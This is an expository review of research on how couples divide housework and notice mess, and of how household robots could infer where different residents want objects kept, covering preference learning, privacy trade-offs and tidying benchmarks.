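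In The Conversation, McClelland and Sliwa imagine a couple, Jack and Jill, who want to share the chores equally. Both see dishes in the sink, but only Jill also sees them as "to be washed" and feels a tug to wash them. She can either wash them or put up with the tug. The University of Cambridge's *Wiping down the countertop* describes this as a choice between doing more of the labour and carrying more of the mental load. McClelland and Sliwa trace the difference to upbringing, including the extra chores that girls do, and think people can change it with practice. For example, a man might look for crumbs every time he waits for the kettle.

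In the experiments by Thébaud and colleagues and by Pessin and Munger, Jack could give a photograph of the sink the same messiness rating as Jill and still not feel the tug to clean it. Men and women also agreed on how urgently a room needed cleaning. That question comes closer to measuring the tug, but it directs people's attention to cleaning. A better test would give people another reason to be in an untidy kitchen and record what they did or remembered. McClelland and Sliwa's hypothesis fits the pattern of housework, but the photograph experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

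The alternative is that both partners see the mess but other people hold only one of them responsible. The evidence for this is stronger, at least on responsibility, because two experiments with different materials found that participants assigned more of it to women. The evidence for a harsher reaction from visitors is mixed. Both accounts could be true of the same couple. If Jill gets the blame for dirty dishes, she will wash them more often, and McClelland and Sliwa argue that people learn to see a task by doing it. After a few years, Jack might notice less than she does because nobody expected him to notice.

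McClelland and Sliwa do not think this excuses Jack, because he can still work out what needs doing by deliberately checking. They compare him to a learner driver, who has to learn when to change gear as well as how.

Munger's original explanation, that some people simply mind mess less, also holds in part. Men and women gave similar ratings on average, but ratings varied widely between individuals. For rooms with adults' mess, the average rating was 76.7 with a standard deviation of 21.8, so differences of 20 or 30 points between two people were common. Although some of that spread came from differences between the pictures, the similar averages for men and women are little guide to whether Hallie and her partner agree about a coat.

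### Clutter, mood and cortisol

*No place like home* (Saxbe and Repetti, 2010) linked the way people talk about their homes to the stress hormone cortisol, which normally falls from morning to evening. Sixty spouses from two-income couples gave tours of their own homes, and software counted certain words they used. The researchers combined words for clutter and unfinished work into a "stressful home" score, and words for restfulness and nature into a "restorative home" score. They then tracked the spouses' mood and cortisol over the next three weekdays.

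Wives with higher stressful-home scores had a less steep fall in cortisol, a pattern that researchers associate with poorer health, and their mood became more depressed over the day. Wives with higher restorative scores had a steeper fall and became less depressed. These associations remained after the researchers controlled for marital satisfaction and neuroticism.

The study does not show that clutter causes stress. Saxbe and Repetti scored the words people used, not the number of objects in their homes, and an exhausted woman may call a room a mess when she would describe it more kindly after a holiday. Long working hours could also leave her both stressed and short of time to tidy. The tours came before the cortisol samples, but the stress could have started months before either.

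Stress can also come from the other person in the home. In *For Better or Worse?*, Saxbe and Repetti followed 30 married couples who gave saliva samples four times a day for three days, and found that when one spouse's cortisol was higher, the other's tended to be higher too. Running the home may be another source of stress. A report from the Council on Contemporary Families is titled *Managing the Household is a Stressor for Mothers But Not Fathers*. If managing the household is what stresses mothers, a robot that clears the floor would help only if they didn't have to manage the robot.

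To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have someone tidy a randomly chosen half of a group of homes for a month, without the residents organising it, then compare cortisol between the two groups of residents. If those in the tidied homes showed no improvement, clutter itself would be an unlikely cause.

### Same-sex couples, flatmates and families

Most of this research is about a man and a woman who live together. Dours and Eaton (2025) summarise earlier findings that same-gender couples usually divide unpaid work more equally than different-gender couples, and that women's couples divide it more equally than men's. In Italy, *Beyond Conservative Gender Roles* (Geremia and Vitali, 2025) found that most respondents in same-sex couples reported an equal division, even where only one partner had a job. The sample was small and not representative.

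McLean, Musolino and colleagues (2023), in *The management of cognitive labour in same-gender couples*, interviewed 16 couples without children and found that they divided the mental work according to each partner's strengths. That is a reasonable way to share it, though it could leave all the noticing to the partner who is good at it.

Equal sharing in these couples fits both accounts of the dispute. When both partners are women, others have no man to excuse, so gender expectations do not single out either partner. The two women may also have grown up doing similar chores and learned to notice similar tasks. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need to know how each partner was brought up as well as how the couple divides the work.

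*Emerging Adults, Emerging Inequality* (Drapper, 2024) examines gender and domestic labour among student flatmates, where marriage can't explain who is expected to clean. Johnson (2017) studied blame by showing 40 people pictures of dorm rooms that were either clean or messy, with one occupant or two. Participants rated the occupant of a shared room more positively. They may have put some of the blame for the mess on the room-mate, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 20 people.

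Teenagers and grandparents hardly figure in the experiments on responsibility. In Pessin and Munger's pictures, children cause mess, but participants could assign the cleaning only on a scale from the pictured person to the spouse. Participants rated children's mess as messier than adults' mess, yet expected visitors to hold it less against the occupant. They also gave women slightly more responsibility for clearing it. Munger cautions that the generated pictures of children's mess may simply have contained more mess. Participants could not answer that a fifteen-year-old should pick up her own jumper, so the results don't show how a robot should treat her if she leaves it lying around.

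### What silence tells a robot

A robot might move something in a shared room and take a resident's silence as consent. How much the silence is worth depends on whether he would have spoken up if he objected. Let *a* be the probability that he accepts the change, as the robot estimates it beforehand. If he accepts it, he says nothing. If he doesn't, he complains only if he notices the change, with probability *n*, and then thinks it is up to him to say something, with probability *r*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he accepts the change, given that he is silent, is

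*P*(accepts | silent) = *a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *nr*)]

Suppose the robot starts with no idea, so *a* is 0.5. His silence raises the probability to 0.84 if *n* and *r* are both 0.9, but only to 0.57 if they are both 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they show why silence is poor evidence on either account of the less tidy partner. If he doesn't see household tasks, *n* is low. McClelland and Sliwa point out that someone who doesn't see that a counter needs wiping is also less likely to notice that somebody has wiped it. If he sees the tasks but everyone treats the room as his partner's responsibility, *r* may be low, because he doesn't think it is his place to question how the room is arranged.

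A resident who hasn't noticed might object once the robot shows him a picture of what it moved. He would learn nothing from the picture if he had noticed but thought the room was not his business, so the robot would have to ask what he wants and give his answer some weight.

The same problem arises before the robot has moved anything. Hallie's partner may leave the coat on the sofa without wanting it there, especially if Hallie always moves it first. People who do most of the tidying, like Hallie, also leave some things where they are despite considering them untidy.

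The main tidier's behavior is also imperfect evidence of what she wants. Thébaud suggests that many women clean frantically before unexpected visitors arrive because they fear how others will see the mess, not because they love cleaning. A robot that copied such a woman would keep her home ready for visitors even when nobody was coming.

A robot could take over some of the work that Daminger found women doing, by noticing that coats have nowhere to go and suggesting hooks to both partners. The couple would still have to decide, which most of her couples already did together. But someone would also have to check that the robot had understood, and if the couple divided that job as Daminger's couples divided monitoring, the woman would usually do it.

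## What a tidy room reveals about the people who live in it

A robot that learns little from residents' silence can still learn from the state of their rooms. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually been acting in a place long before a robot arrives, so the state of the place already reflects what they want. In their main example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room. Relatively few of the ways she could have behaved there would have left it intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about vases.

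### Working backwards from the room

Shah and colleagues describe Alice's preferences by a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of the room that might matter to her, such as the number of broken vases. They assume that she acts more or less sensibly: the better an action serves θ, the likelier she is to take it, though she sometimes makes mistakes. Let τ be a possible history, a sequence of states and actions that ends in the state the robot sees, *s*₀. If Alice's preferences are θ, the probability of finding the room in that state is the sum over all such histories:

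*P*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ_τ *P*(τ | θ)

Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the preferences given the room:

*P*(θ | *s*₀) ∝ *P*(*s*₀ | θ) *P*(θ)

Here *P*(θ) is the probability the robot assigned to those preferences before seeing the room. Computing the whole distribution is slow, so the researchers' program searches for the single θ that best explains the room. The program learns little about whether Alice likes the carpet, because the room would look much the same either way.

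They tested the program in small simulated worlds laid out on a grid. When it saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, it concluded that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked more. In another world, Alice had put one of two batteries into a toy train. The program inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain why one was gone. Even with a single resident, the same state can fit several sets of preferences.

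The inference also depends on how long Alice has been working. If she picked two apples in a few steps, she probably wants apples, but if it took her a hundred steps, she can't care about them much. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem at home. Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state is a poor guide to how clean he wants it.

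Adding up every possible history is feasible only in a very small world. Lindner and colleagues instead trained neural networks to simulate backwards from an observed state. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, their program learned to balance fairly well, with some falls. A cruder program, which only tried to keep things similar to the snapshot, did as well or better at running but never learned to balance. A robot that adopts a room's present arrangement as its goal is using the same method as the cruder program.

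People make such inferences easily. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed participants single images, such as a figure standing on a grid with three gems, and asked what the figure's goal was. Their program samples a few pasts and futures that pass through the moment shown, and its answers closely matched people's. It needed about ten samples for each possible goal, while an earlier method used more than 300,000.

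*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) works from behaviour instead of a snapshot. It gives a language model examples of what a user has done and a list of possible preferences, then asks which preference applies to the current task. All of these methods assume that one person's wishes explain the evidence.

### Two residents, one arrangement

Suppose the robot finds the coat in Hallie's closet. Hallie and her partner may both want it there, or only she may, or only he may, or neither. If Hallie always gets to the coat first and puts it where she likes, the robot can rule out the two cases in which she prefers the sofa. It has learned nothing about which of the remaining two is true. With θ_A for Hallie's preferences and θ_B for her partner's,

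*P*(*s*₀ | θ_A, θ_B) = *P*(*s*₀ | θ_A)

and so, unless the robot assumes that couples tend to agree, *P*(θ_B | *s*₀) = *P*(θ_B). The robot could look at the closet every day for a year without becoming any more certain about the partner.

He could have moved the coat back to the sofa, just as Alice could have broken the vase. Leaving it would be decent evidence of what he wants if moving it back had no consequences, but it might start an argument, and he may not care enough about the coat to have one. For many objects he never has the chance, because they are already back in place when he comes into the room. Shah and colleagues found that their program fails in a similar situation. When they put the vase where Alice would never have walked, its survival was no evidence of what she wanted, so the program gave the vase almost no weight and the robot walked straight through it.

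Treating a household as one person can also produce preferences that nobody in it holds. Alice and Liam, a couple in New Zealand, compromised by keeping their kitchen counter bare except for a corner for his olives and spices. A program that assumed one person had arranged the kitchen would infer that this person likes bare counters with a corner full of spices. It would then maintain that arrangement even if Liam gave up cooking.

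Lindner and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. They write that in any realistic setting, many people shape the state at once and constrain one another, and that handling this will probably require new algorithms. Shah and colleagues had suggested modelling a place as the work of several people who have different goals but share some background conditions, such as not breaking vases. This could help a robot learn what everyone in a home avoids, but it would not help with the coat, because there people disagree about the goal itself.

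### Whoever minds first acts first

One resident may make most of the placements, because people differ in how soon an undone task bothers them. In *An Integrative Theory of the Division of Domestic Labor*, Alberts, Tracy and Trethewey (2011) borrow the idea of a response threshold from research on ants and bees. The threshold is the point at which an undone task disturbs someone enough to make them do it. Suppose one partner minds when the rubbish nears the rim of the wastebasket, and the other would mind only once it spilled onto the floor. The more sensitive partner always empties the basket before it spills, so the other never feels the need to. With practice, the more sensitive partner also becomes the household's expert at the job, and both come to see it as that partner's responsibility.

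*Response Thresholds Predict Domestic Labor Conflict and Labor Allocation in Marital Dyads* (Knight, 2012) tested the theory on 155 married couples, measuring thresholds with photographs as well as written questions. People did more housework when their own threshold was lower and their partner's was higher. *Testing Thresholds in the Integrative Theory of the Division of Domestic Labor* (Riforgiate, 2011) surveyed same-sex roommates and found that those whose thresholds differed argued more often and were less satisfied with each other. Both studies rely on questionnaires, so housework and conflict could partly shape thresholds as well. Knight's couples had been married for 20 years on average, and someone who has done the laundry for that long may have become more bothered by a full basket.

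The theory is about who does a task, but it has a consequence for a robot that learns from rooms. In a made-up example, residents A and B are awake for sixteen hours a day. One object gets left out each hour, and the same sixteen objects come out in the same order every day. A puts everything away once three objects are out, and B would do so at six. They disagree about where each object goes.

While A is at home, the pile never reaches six, so B never tidies. Every object put away is where A chose. The robot would also conclude that this household tolerates no more than two things lying about, although B would not mind five.

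Now suppose A is away every seventh day, having cleared up the night before. B tidies when six objects are out and again after six more. A returns the next morning and puts away the last four. Over the week, B puts away 12 of 112 objects, or 11%, despite having the home alone for 14% of the time.

Even that trace of B's order is gone by the twelfth hour of the day A returns, because the same objects come out again and A puts them back in A's places. On the other five days the robot would see none of B's order. If the robot took each object's most frequent place over the week as its goal, it would reproduce A's order for all sixteen objects.

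A does not always arrange things to suit A's own tastes. A may put B's reading glasses where B likes them, just as Alice leaves Liam's spices out. The room then reflects some of B's wishes, but only those that A knows about and is willing to go along with.

A can pre-empt B even when both have the same threshold. This matters because the photograph experiments found that men and women rate mess much alike on average. If both A and B have a threshold of six and A tidies every five hours out of habit, the pile never gets past five, so B never tidies.

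Alberts and colleagues found a hint of this in focus groups with 33 students who lived in same-sex households. The women were more likely to describe cleaning on a schedule, while the men talked about cleaning when the place looked dirty. A might also tidy first because A gets home earlier, or because visitors would blame A for the mess. The bias arises whenever one person usually tidies first, whatever the reason. If A and B each tidied first half the time, the rooms would show a mixture of both orders, and the robot still couldn't tell which parts were whose.

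### Telling the residents apart

More pictures of the room would not solve this, because they would mostly show more of A's work. The robot needs evidence about each person, and collecting any of it means the residents give up some privacy.

The robot could record who moved what. When it has not seen the move, it has to work out who was responsible. *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turns this problem into a test inspired by detective stories. Two simulated people go about a home, and the solver must say which of them did something, such as turning on the laundry, after seeing as little of the replay as possible. People did better than GPT-4, a 2023 model, and better than a program that had learned each character's habits and simulated what they would do next. So even this small puzzle relies on a step-by-step record and knowledge of how each resident usually behaves.

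In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) built a robot that infers who owns objects by watching who uses them. On an invented log of one day in an office, it answered every ownership question correctly, but only a third of them when the researchers withheld its records of people handling things. On three hours of sitcom footage, it scored 84%, which fell to 50% when they introduced identity swaps at a rate of 50%.

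Such a robot could misjudge who owns what in a home where one person does most of the tidying. The system counts picking something up as fairly strong evidence of ownership, so if Hallie hangs up her partner's coat every evening, it may classify the coat as hers or shared. A log of who moved what would still help the robot in the worked example, because it would show that A made 100 of the 112 placements and that the robot therefore has little data about B.

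To keep such a log, the system recognises people from numerical descriptions of their faces and bodies. It stores these instead of photographs, but they can still identify someone, so Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone involved and recommend limiting who can access the records and how long a robot keeps them. Guests in a home may not know that the robot keeps such records. A less intrusive record would note only who was at home, which would be enough to attribute to B the twelve objects put away while A was out. However, it would also show when the home was empty, and B might have put things where A would want to find them, so the placements might not reflect B's own preferences.

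Objects that move back and forth are another clue. If keys keep returning to a bookshelf after someone has moved them to the table, two people may disagree about where the keys belong, or they may just be following a routine. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated households in which one resident falls ill for ten days. That person's glass moves from the kitchen to the bedside and later back again, though nobody has changed their mind about where glasses belong.

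The robots that coped best with this kept a full history of where they had seen each object. A simple rule that searched the rooms in that history, starting with the most recent, found the object in the first room 82% of the time. Language models that could consult only their own summaries did so 76 or 77% of the time. The summaries recorded where things went during the illness, but none of the 426 notes that did this, including some by a model that also kept the history, mentioned that anyone was ill.

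The history that helps the robot also reveals things about the residents. Wang and Srivastava's robots record by name who is in each room, and a person reading the log could easily notice that someone had spent a week in bed. Deleting old entries would protect the residents, but it can also make the robot perform worse. When the illness returned, the simple rule did better than it had the first time, but it lost that whole improvement if the researchers had erased the record of the first illness. The log takes up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so there is no need to delete entries to save space.

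A robot can identify who made a complaint, but people who object may keep quiet. Knight found that couples were more likely to avoid the subject of housework when one of them thought that doing the job was easier than arguing about it, or that the issue wasn't worth a fight. If the resident with the lower threshold also does most of the complaining, a robot that counts complaints will further favour the person whose order it already sees. The robot would have to listen to residents' conversations, including their quarrels, to hear the complaints they make to each other. A button for objections would collect much less information, though someone would have to decide whether the other residents could see who had pressed it.

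A private room or drawer could show B's order without A's corrections. This fits Lindner and colleagues' requirement that a robot separate what a person arranged from what they could not control. The robot may still learn little about the kitchen this way, because someone who leaves clothes on their own bedroom floor may want clear worktops where they cook. Looking in these places is also unusually intrusive, since people keep medicines, letters and presents there partly so that others won't see them. B could instead choose one shelf to show the robot.

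Finally, the robot could ask each resident privately what they want. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot might tell Alice when its inference conflicts with her instructions and ask her what she wants. With two residents, separate conversations would keep one person's answer from shaping the other's, and the robot wouldn't need a bedroom camera or a log of anyone's movements. But it would hold opinions that the residents may have chosen not to share with each other, and its actions could reveal them. If Liam told it privately that he wanted the whole counter for cooking, and it began leaving his pans out, Alice would know that he had asked.

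## Robot learning studies of where one person puts things

Even a robot that knew exactly which things Hallie had put where would soon come across something it had never seen her put away. Robotics researchers have studied this problem for one person at a time, by giving a program examples of where someone puts things and testing whether it can predict where that person would put something else.

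### From real kitchens to language models

Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, first studied how people organise their own kitchens. They published the data for other researchers to use and tested it on the task of returning an object to its place. For this task they used classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to put new cases into categories. The classifiers used facts about an object and its user to predict where in that user's home the object would be.

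With this method, researchers have to decide in advance which facts about a person matter. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, avoided that by borrowing collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. If two people have agreed about many things, one person's choices help to predict the other's. The researchers asked 1,284 people online whether they would keep pairs of groceries on the same shelf, and recorded the answers as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "maybe" and 1 for "yes". There were 179 pairs, but each person rated only about 30, so the program had to estimate the rest. It predicts person *j*'s rating of pair *i* as

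*r̂*_ij = μ + *b*_i + *b*_j + *s*_i · *t*_j

Here μ is the average of all ratings, *b*_i is how far people in general rate this pair above or below that average, and *b*_j is how readily this person gives high ratings. The last term represents personal taste. The program gives every pair a short list of numbers, *s*_i, and every person another, *t*_j, and adjusts them until its predictions fit the known ratings. People tend to rate salt and pepper highly, which *b*_i captures. Only some people group things by shape, and the last term can distinguish them from the rest.

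Next, the program uses the ratings to group the objects, with one shelf for each group. It treats the objects as points joined by links, with stronger links for higher ratings, and separates them into groups while cutting as little total link strength as it can. A perfect grouping may not exist, because someone can want pasta stored with rice and with tomato sauce but want the rice and sauce apart. Abdo and colleagues asked 16 people to rate every pair from a set of 11 objects, then showed them shelves computed from their own ratings. Only five accepted the shelves unchanged, though participants moved just two objects on average.

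With 20 ratings from a new person, the program predicted the others with an average F-score of 0.63. A method that gave everyone the same prediction scored 0.45. (The F-score is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.)

A robot can also collect ratings without asking, by looking at somebody's shelves. It records a 1 for two objects on the same shelf and a 0 for two objects on different shelves. In a demonstration, the researchers moved the coffee from the shelf with the tea to the shelf with the flour, and the program then planned separate shelves for cake mix and sugar. The program treats everything on the shelves as arranged by one user. In a shared kitchen, one resident could move the coffee and change where the robot puts another resident's sugar.

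In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) predicted exact positions, such as where a fork goes beside a plate. They recruited 75 people through social media to arrange simulated scenes in a web browser, including a dining table and an office desk. Their system, NeatNet, has two neural networks. An encoder compresses the positions of a person's objects into a short list of numbers, *u*, and a position predictor uses *u* to predict coordinates for a given list of objects. The researchers trained the two together so that the predictor would reproduce the scene given to the encoder. Because *u* is too short to store every coordinate, it has to capture more general habits. When the researchers limited *u* to two numbers and plotted each person's values for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

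Eight people whose data the researchers had kept out of training scored the arrangements from 0 to 10. They gave NeatNet's dining table 9.1 and its desk 8.9, compared with 7.0 and 7.8 for arrangements that were neat but not personalised. NeatNet's dining table also scored higher than an exact copy of the person's own arrangement, which got 8.6, because NeatNet used other people's scenes to correct small misalignments.

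If one person arranges several scenes, NeatNet averages the estimates of *u* from those scenes. This makes sense for one person, whose handedness doesn't change between scenes. But if a left-handed and a right-handed resident took turns laying the table and the robot treated them as one user, the average could fall between the two clusters and suit neither resident.

NeatNet and collaborative filtering both need data from many other people before they can help a new user. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) replaced this data with a language model, which has already learned a great deal about objects from text. Suppose a user tells the robot that a yellow shirt and white socks belong in a drawer, and that a black shirt and a dark purple shirt belong in the closet. The language model summarises these four examples as a rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured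 clothes go in the closet. The robot then photographs each object on the floor and decides which of the rule's categories it belongs to. Navy socks count as dark clothing, so they go in the closet.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. It placed 91.2% of new objects correctly. Accuracy fell to 78.5% when the language model saw the examples but did not write a summary, and to 45.6% when it saw no examples. Random guessing would have been right about 30% of the time. When a person wrote the summary, accuracy was 97.5%, so most of the method's errors came from the model's summaries rather than from how it applied them.

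A real robot then put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. It failed to find some objects, misidentified others and sometimes fumbled, but with a clear rule to follow, the language model chose the right place for every category it was given.

### People who don't follow a simple rule

The correct answers in TidyBot's scenarios follow rules such as "put shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet". Ramachandruni and Chernova wanted to know how well the same methods would work with real people, so they created the PARSEC dataset. It contains 432 arrangements by 72 online workers, six from each, and covers 93 categories of object and 15 environments. Each worker had one of five jobs: stocking a pantry, stocking a fridge, organising a bathroom cabinet, organising a bedroom dresser, or decorating a display shelf. The researchers told the workers to place only the objects they considered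 relevant.

Ramachandruni and Chernova made about 250 test examples from each of the 432 arrangements by removing different objects, for a total of 110,000. This gives a program many situations to practise on, but the examples still represent the tastes of only 72 people, about five for each environment.

The researchers compared five workers' arrangements of a fridge with those of two invented personas who followed fixed rules, such as keeping soda cans and eggs on the top shelf of the door. The workers were less consistent than the personas from one arrangement to the next, and they differed from one another in more varied ways. The personas' consistency is unsurprising, since they followed rules, and one fridge is a small sample. But the comparison suggests that a high score on rule-based scenarios is weak evidence of how well a robot would do with Hallie.

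ContextSortLM, the researchers' own method, allows for this inconsistency by letting an object have more than one right place. Suppose someone has arranged a fridge five times, with the juice in the door three times and on the top shelf twice. The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of rules for each of the five arrangements. Some of the rules put juice in the door and others put it on the top shelf.
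2. A second request to the language model merges the rules into one structured record. The entry for juice lists both places, where a simple list of all the rules would contradict itself.
3. The program describes what is already in the fridge today as lines of computer code, each of which puts one object on one shelf, and adds the record of preferences.
4. The language model continues the code with a line for each new object. If the door is full of sauces today, it can put the juice on the top shelf without breaking a rule.

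Ramachandruni and Chernova compared ContextSortLM with six other methods. One was a version of APRICOT, which normally asks the user questions but was tested here without them. Another, ConSOR, uses only the objects already in place, not earlier arrangements. They also tested an extended form of collaborative filtering that uses both. Each method's score is the average share of objects it put exactly where the person had put them.

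| Method | What it uses to represent the person | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | A record that allows several places for an object | 0.59 |
| APRICOT without questions | One written description based on all five arrangements | 0.53 |
| TidyBot | Rules based on one arrangement, chosen at random | 0.44 |
| ConSOR | The objects already in place | 0.37 |
| Collaborative filtering | Predicted ratings of pairs of objects | 0.28 |
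| NeatNet | A short list of numbers | 0.28 |
| Extended collaborative filtering | Ratings of pairs and the objects already in place | 0.23 |

TidyBot's 0.44 is far below the 91.2% it achieved on its own scenarios, partly because it is built to learn from a single example arrangement and had to ignore the other four examples. NeatNet was also at a disadvantage, because it learns from many people arranging the same scene and the test had only about five people per environment. The three language-model methods all ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably do better.

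Even the best method put about two in five objects in a different place than the person had. Some of these misses may not matter, because in a cabinet with identical shelves, a person may want all the mugs together without caring whether they are on the left or the right. When the shelves were fairly empty, all the methods made fewer mistakes about which objects belonged together than about which surface to put them on. People also vary from one session to the next, so someone who repeated the task would probably not match their own earlier arrangement perfectly either.

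The researchers also hired 108 online raters to judge 36 examples, with three raters for each. The raters studied a worker's earlier arrangements, then decided which of the arrangements by four methods matched that worker's preferences perfectly. When the surfaces were of several types, 60.7% of raters accepted ContextSortLM's arrangement and only 7.1% accepted APRICOT's, which tended to crowd similar things together. With identical shelves, APRICOT did slightly better. When the identical shelves formed a grid, 27% of raters thought none of the four arrangements was a perfect match.

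Raters also ranked the results, and few of the differences in rank were statistically significant. Ramachandruni and Chernova take this to mean that users tolerate reasonable variations in where things go. But the raters were judging a stranger's shelves after a brief look at how that stranger liked them arranged, and someone who has to find things there every day may be less tolerant.

ContextSortLM can also treat an accident as a preference. If someone once left a coffee mug in the fridge, the record may list the fridge as a place for mugs. The researchers plan to have it ignore such outliers, which seems sensible for one person. In a shared kitchen, though, many of the outliers could come from the resident who tidies least, so ignoring them could discount where that person puts things.

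### Four reasons for a placement

NeatNet's list of numbers may describe Hallie's taste quite well, but she could not read or correct it. Fashae and colleagues therefore tried to describe preferences in terms people would recognise. They give four reasons for putting an object somewhere: spatial practicality (it fits), habitual convenience (it is easy to reach), semantic coherence (it is with related things) and commonsense appropriateness (it is where people would expect it).

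The participants arranged each pictured room once from scratch and once starting from an existing arrangement. They then rated twelve statements, three for each kind of reason, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". A rating one standard deviation higher for spatial practicality was associated with about three times the odds of a higher level of satisfaction. The odds ratio was almost the same for semantic coherence and about 1.9 for habitual convenience.

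The researchers averaged each participant's ratings and scaled them into four weights that add up to 1. A program scores a possible arrangement *X* by the weighted sum

*R*(*X*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*X*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*X*) + *w*₃*f*₃(*X*) + *w*₄*f*₄(*X*)

where each *f* measures how well the arrangement does on one of the four reasons, from 0 to 1. For habitual convenience, the program compares how often people use each object with how easy its surface is to reach. It scores highest when the most-used things are in the easiest places and the least-used things in the hardest. A fondue set on the front of the counter lowers the score just as a kettle on top of a cupboard does.

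For example, take a mug that could go beside the kettle or in the cupboard with the other mugs. The weights below belong to two of the study's participants, but the scores for the mug are invented. (The real program scores all the objects together.)

| Reason | Beside the kettle | In the cupboard | Participant 24's weight | Participant 16's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
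| Habitual convenience | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Semantic coherence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Commonsense appropriateness | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

For Participant 24, who cares most about convenience, the spot beside the kettle scores

0.34 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.68

and the cupboard scores 0.63, so the mug goes beside the kettle. For Participant 16, who cares most about keeping related things together, the kettle scores 0.61 and the cupboard 0.74, so the mug goes in the cupboard.

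A robot could show people these weights and explain that it put the mug by the kettle because they said they like things within reach. Two such people living together could at least see why they disagreed, but the weights might not be the only difference between them. If Participant 24 were taller and found the cupboard easier to reach, the cupboard's convenience score might be 0.6 instead of 0.4. The cupboard would then win by 0.71 to 0.68 with the same weights. The formula has one set of weights and one set of scores, so it cannot represent two people who differ in height or in how often they drink tea.

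There are far too many possible arrangements to score them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search. It places one object at a time, tries many ways of placing the rest, and spends more time on the choices that have led to high scores. Fashae and colleagues tested it on four participants with different weights and compared its ten-object arrangements with the participants' own.

In the kitchen, the program matched nine of Participant 16's placements and eight of Participant 24's. In the living room, it matched six for one participant and four for another, whose four weights were equal. The researchers suggest that kitchens have stronger conventions, while a magazine could reasonably go on several living-room surfaces. Some of the program's mistakes had nothing to do with taste, such as putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both living-room participants and putting Participant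 24's crackers in the fridge.

Four people are too few to show how accurate the method is in general. The program also relied on estimates from the first round of tasks, such as where each object fits best and how often people use it. The researchers could find out how much the personal weights contributed by rerunning the program for the same four people with everyone's weights set equal.

### Aiming for the usual place

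Other researchers have tested robots against what people commonly expect instead of one person's taste. For *Housekeep* (2022), Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues collected people's opinions about where 1,799 household objects belong. A simulated robot has to find the misplaced objects in a house and move them, without being told which ones they are. Ten people judged each pairing of object and room, and a place counted as correct if at least six of them chose it.

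A majority can also accept many places for the same object. For roughly 30% of the objects, 20 or more places around the house passed the test. A robot that follows the common expectation can rule out putting a sponge on the bed, but it may still have to choose between several acceptable places.

*RoboTidy* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 simulated living rooms, bedrooms and kitchens. Annotators decided which containers were acceptable for each object and ranked them if there were several. They considered the object's material, purpose, danger and cleanliness, so sharp tools, for example, belong in a closed container. The researchers fixed these answers before testing any system.

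The system in *RoboTidy* uses a vision-language model to look at the room and what is already in the containers. It chose an acceptable container for 92.7% of objects without examples and 94.6% with them, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. TidyBot did worse with examples in this test, falling from 90.7% to 85.7%, although examples had doubled its accuracy in Wu and colleagues' scenarios, from 45.6% to 91.2%. How much examples help depends on who wrote the answers. Wu and colleagues' scenarios contain many different ways of sorting similar things, so a robot needs examples to know which one applies. In *RoboTidy*, annotators set the acceptable containers, and a model trained on many people's text and pictures can usually guess them.

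There is a good case for starting with the common expectation. It requires no record of what the residents do, so it works on the robot's first day. Guests and new flatmates have a fair chance of finding things. Annotators can include safety rules that a resident's past behaviour might contradict. If the residents disagree, the robot isn't copying whoever tidies most.

But a robot that follows the common expectation can still favor one resident over another. Most people would probably expect to find a coat in a closet or on a hook, so the robot would do what Hallie wants without asking her or her partner. It would also move the batteries out of Nicola's kitchen bowls, where her whole family knows to look for them. Fashae and colleagues' participants agreed on relatively few placements, so the common expectation is more useful for ruling out bad places than for choosing among good ones. Once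 the residents have told the robot where an object goes, it should stop relying on the common expectation for that object.

### People arranging rooms alone

Most of the personal preferences in these studies come from people who answered surveys or arranged pictures on a screen, or from scenarios researchers made up. Exceptions include the kitchens Cha and colleagues studied and an experiment in which 15 people sorted toys into boxes for Abdo and colleagues. The online participants did not have to live with the results, and nobody they lived with could object.

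Other people may still have influenced them. One of Fashae and colleagues' participants mentioned a toddler when explaining how satisfied they were with their kitchen, and the researchers list social influences among the themes that their four reasons do not cover. If Alice took part in such a study, she might leave the olives and spices near the stove because she keeps them there at home. The program would then record her compromise with Liam as her own preference.

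No public dataset appears to record where two residents of the same real home each want things. Of the datasets that come close, those with several people are simulated, and those from real homes record where things are but not who wants them there.

The HOMER dataset, introduced in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* (2022), tracks objects in five households over 60 days. All five households live in copies of the same four-room apartment, and the researchers constructed each household's days from daily schedules and descriptions of chores, which they had collected separately. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023) introduced HOMER+, a version with more variation, and describes such a household as fictional. Neither version was designed to capture disagreements about where objects such as cups belong.

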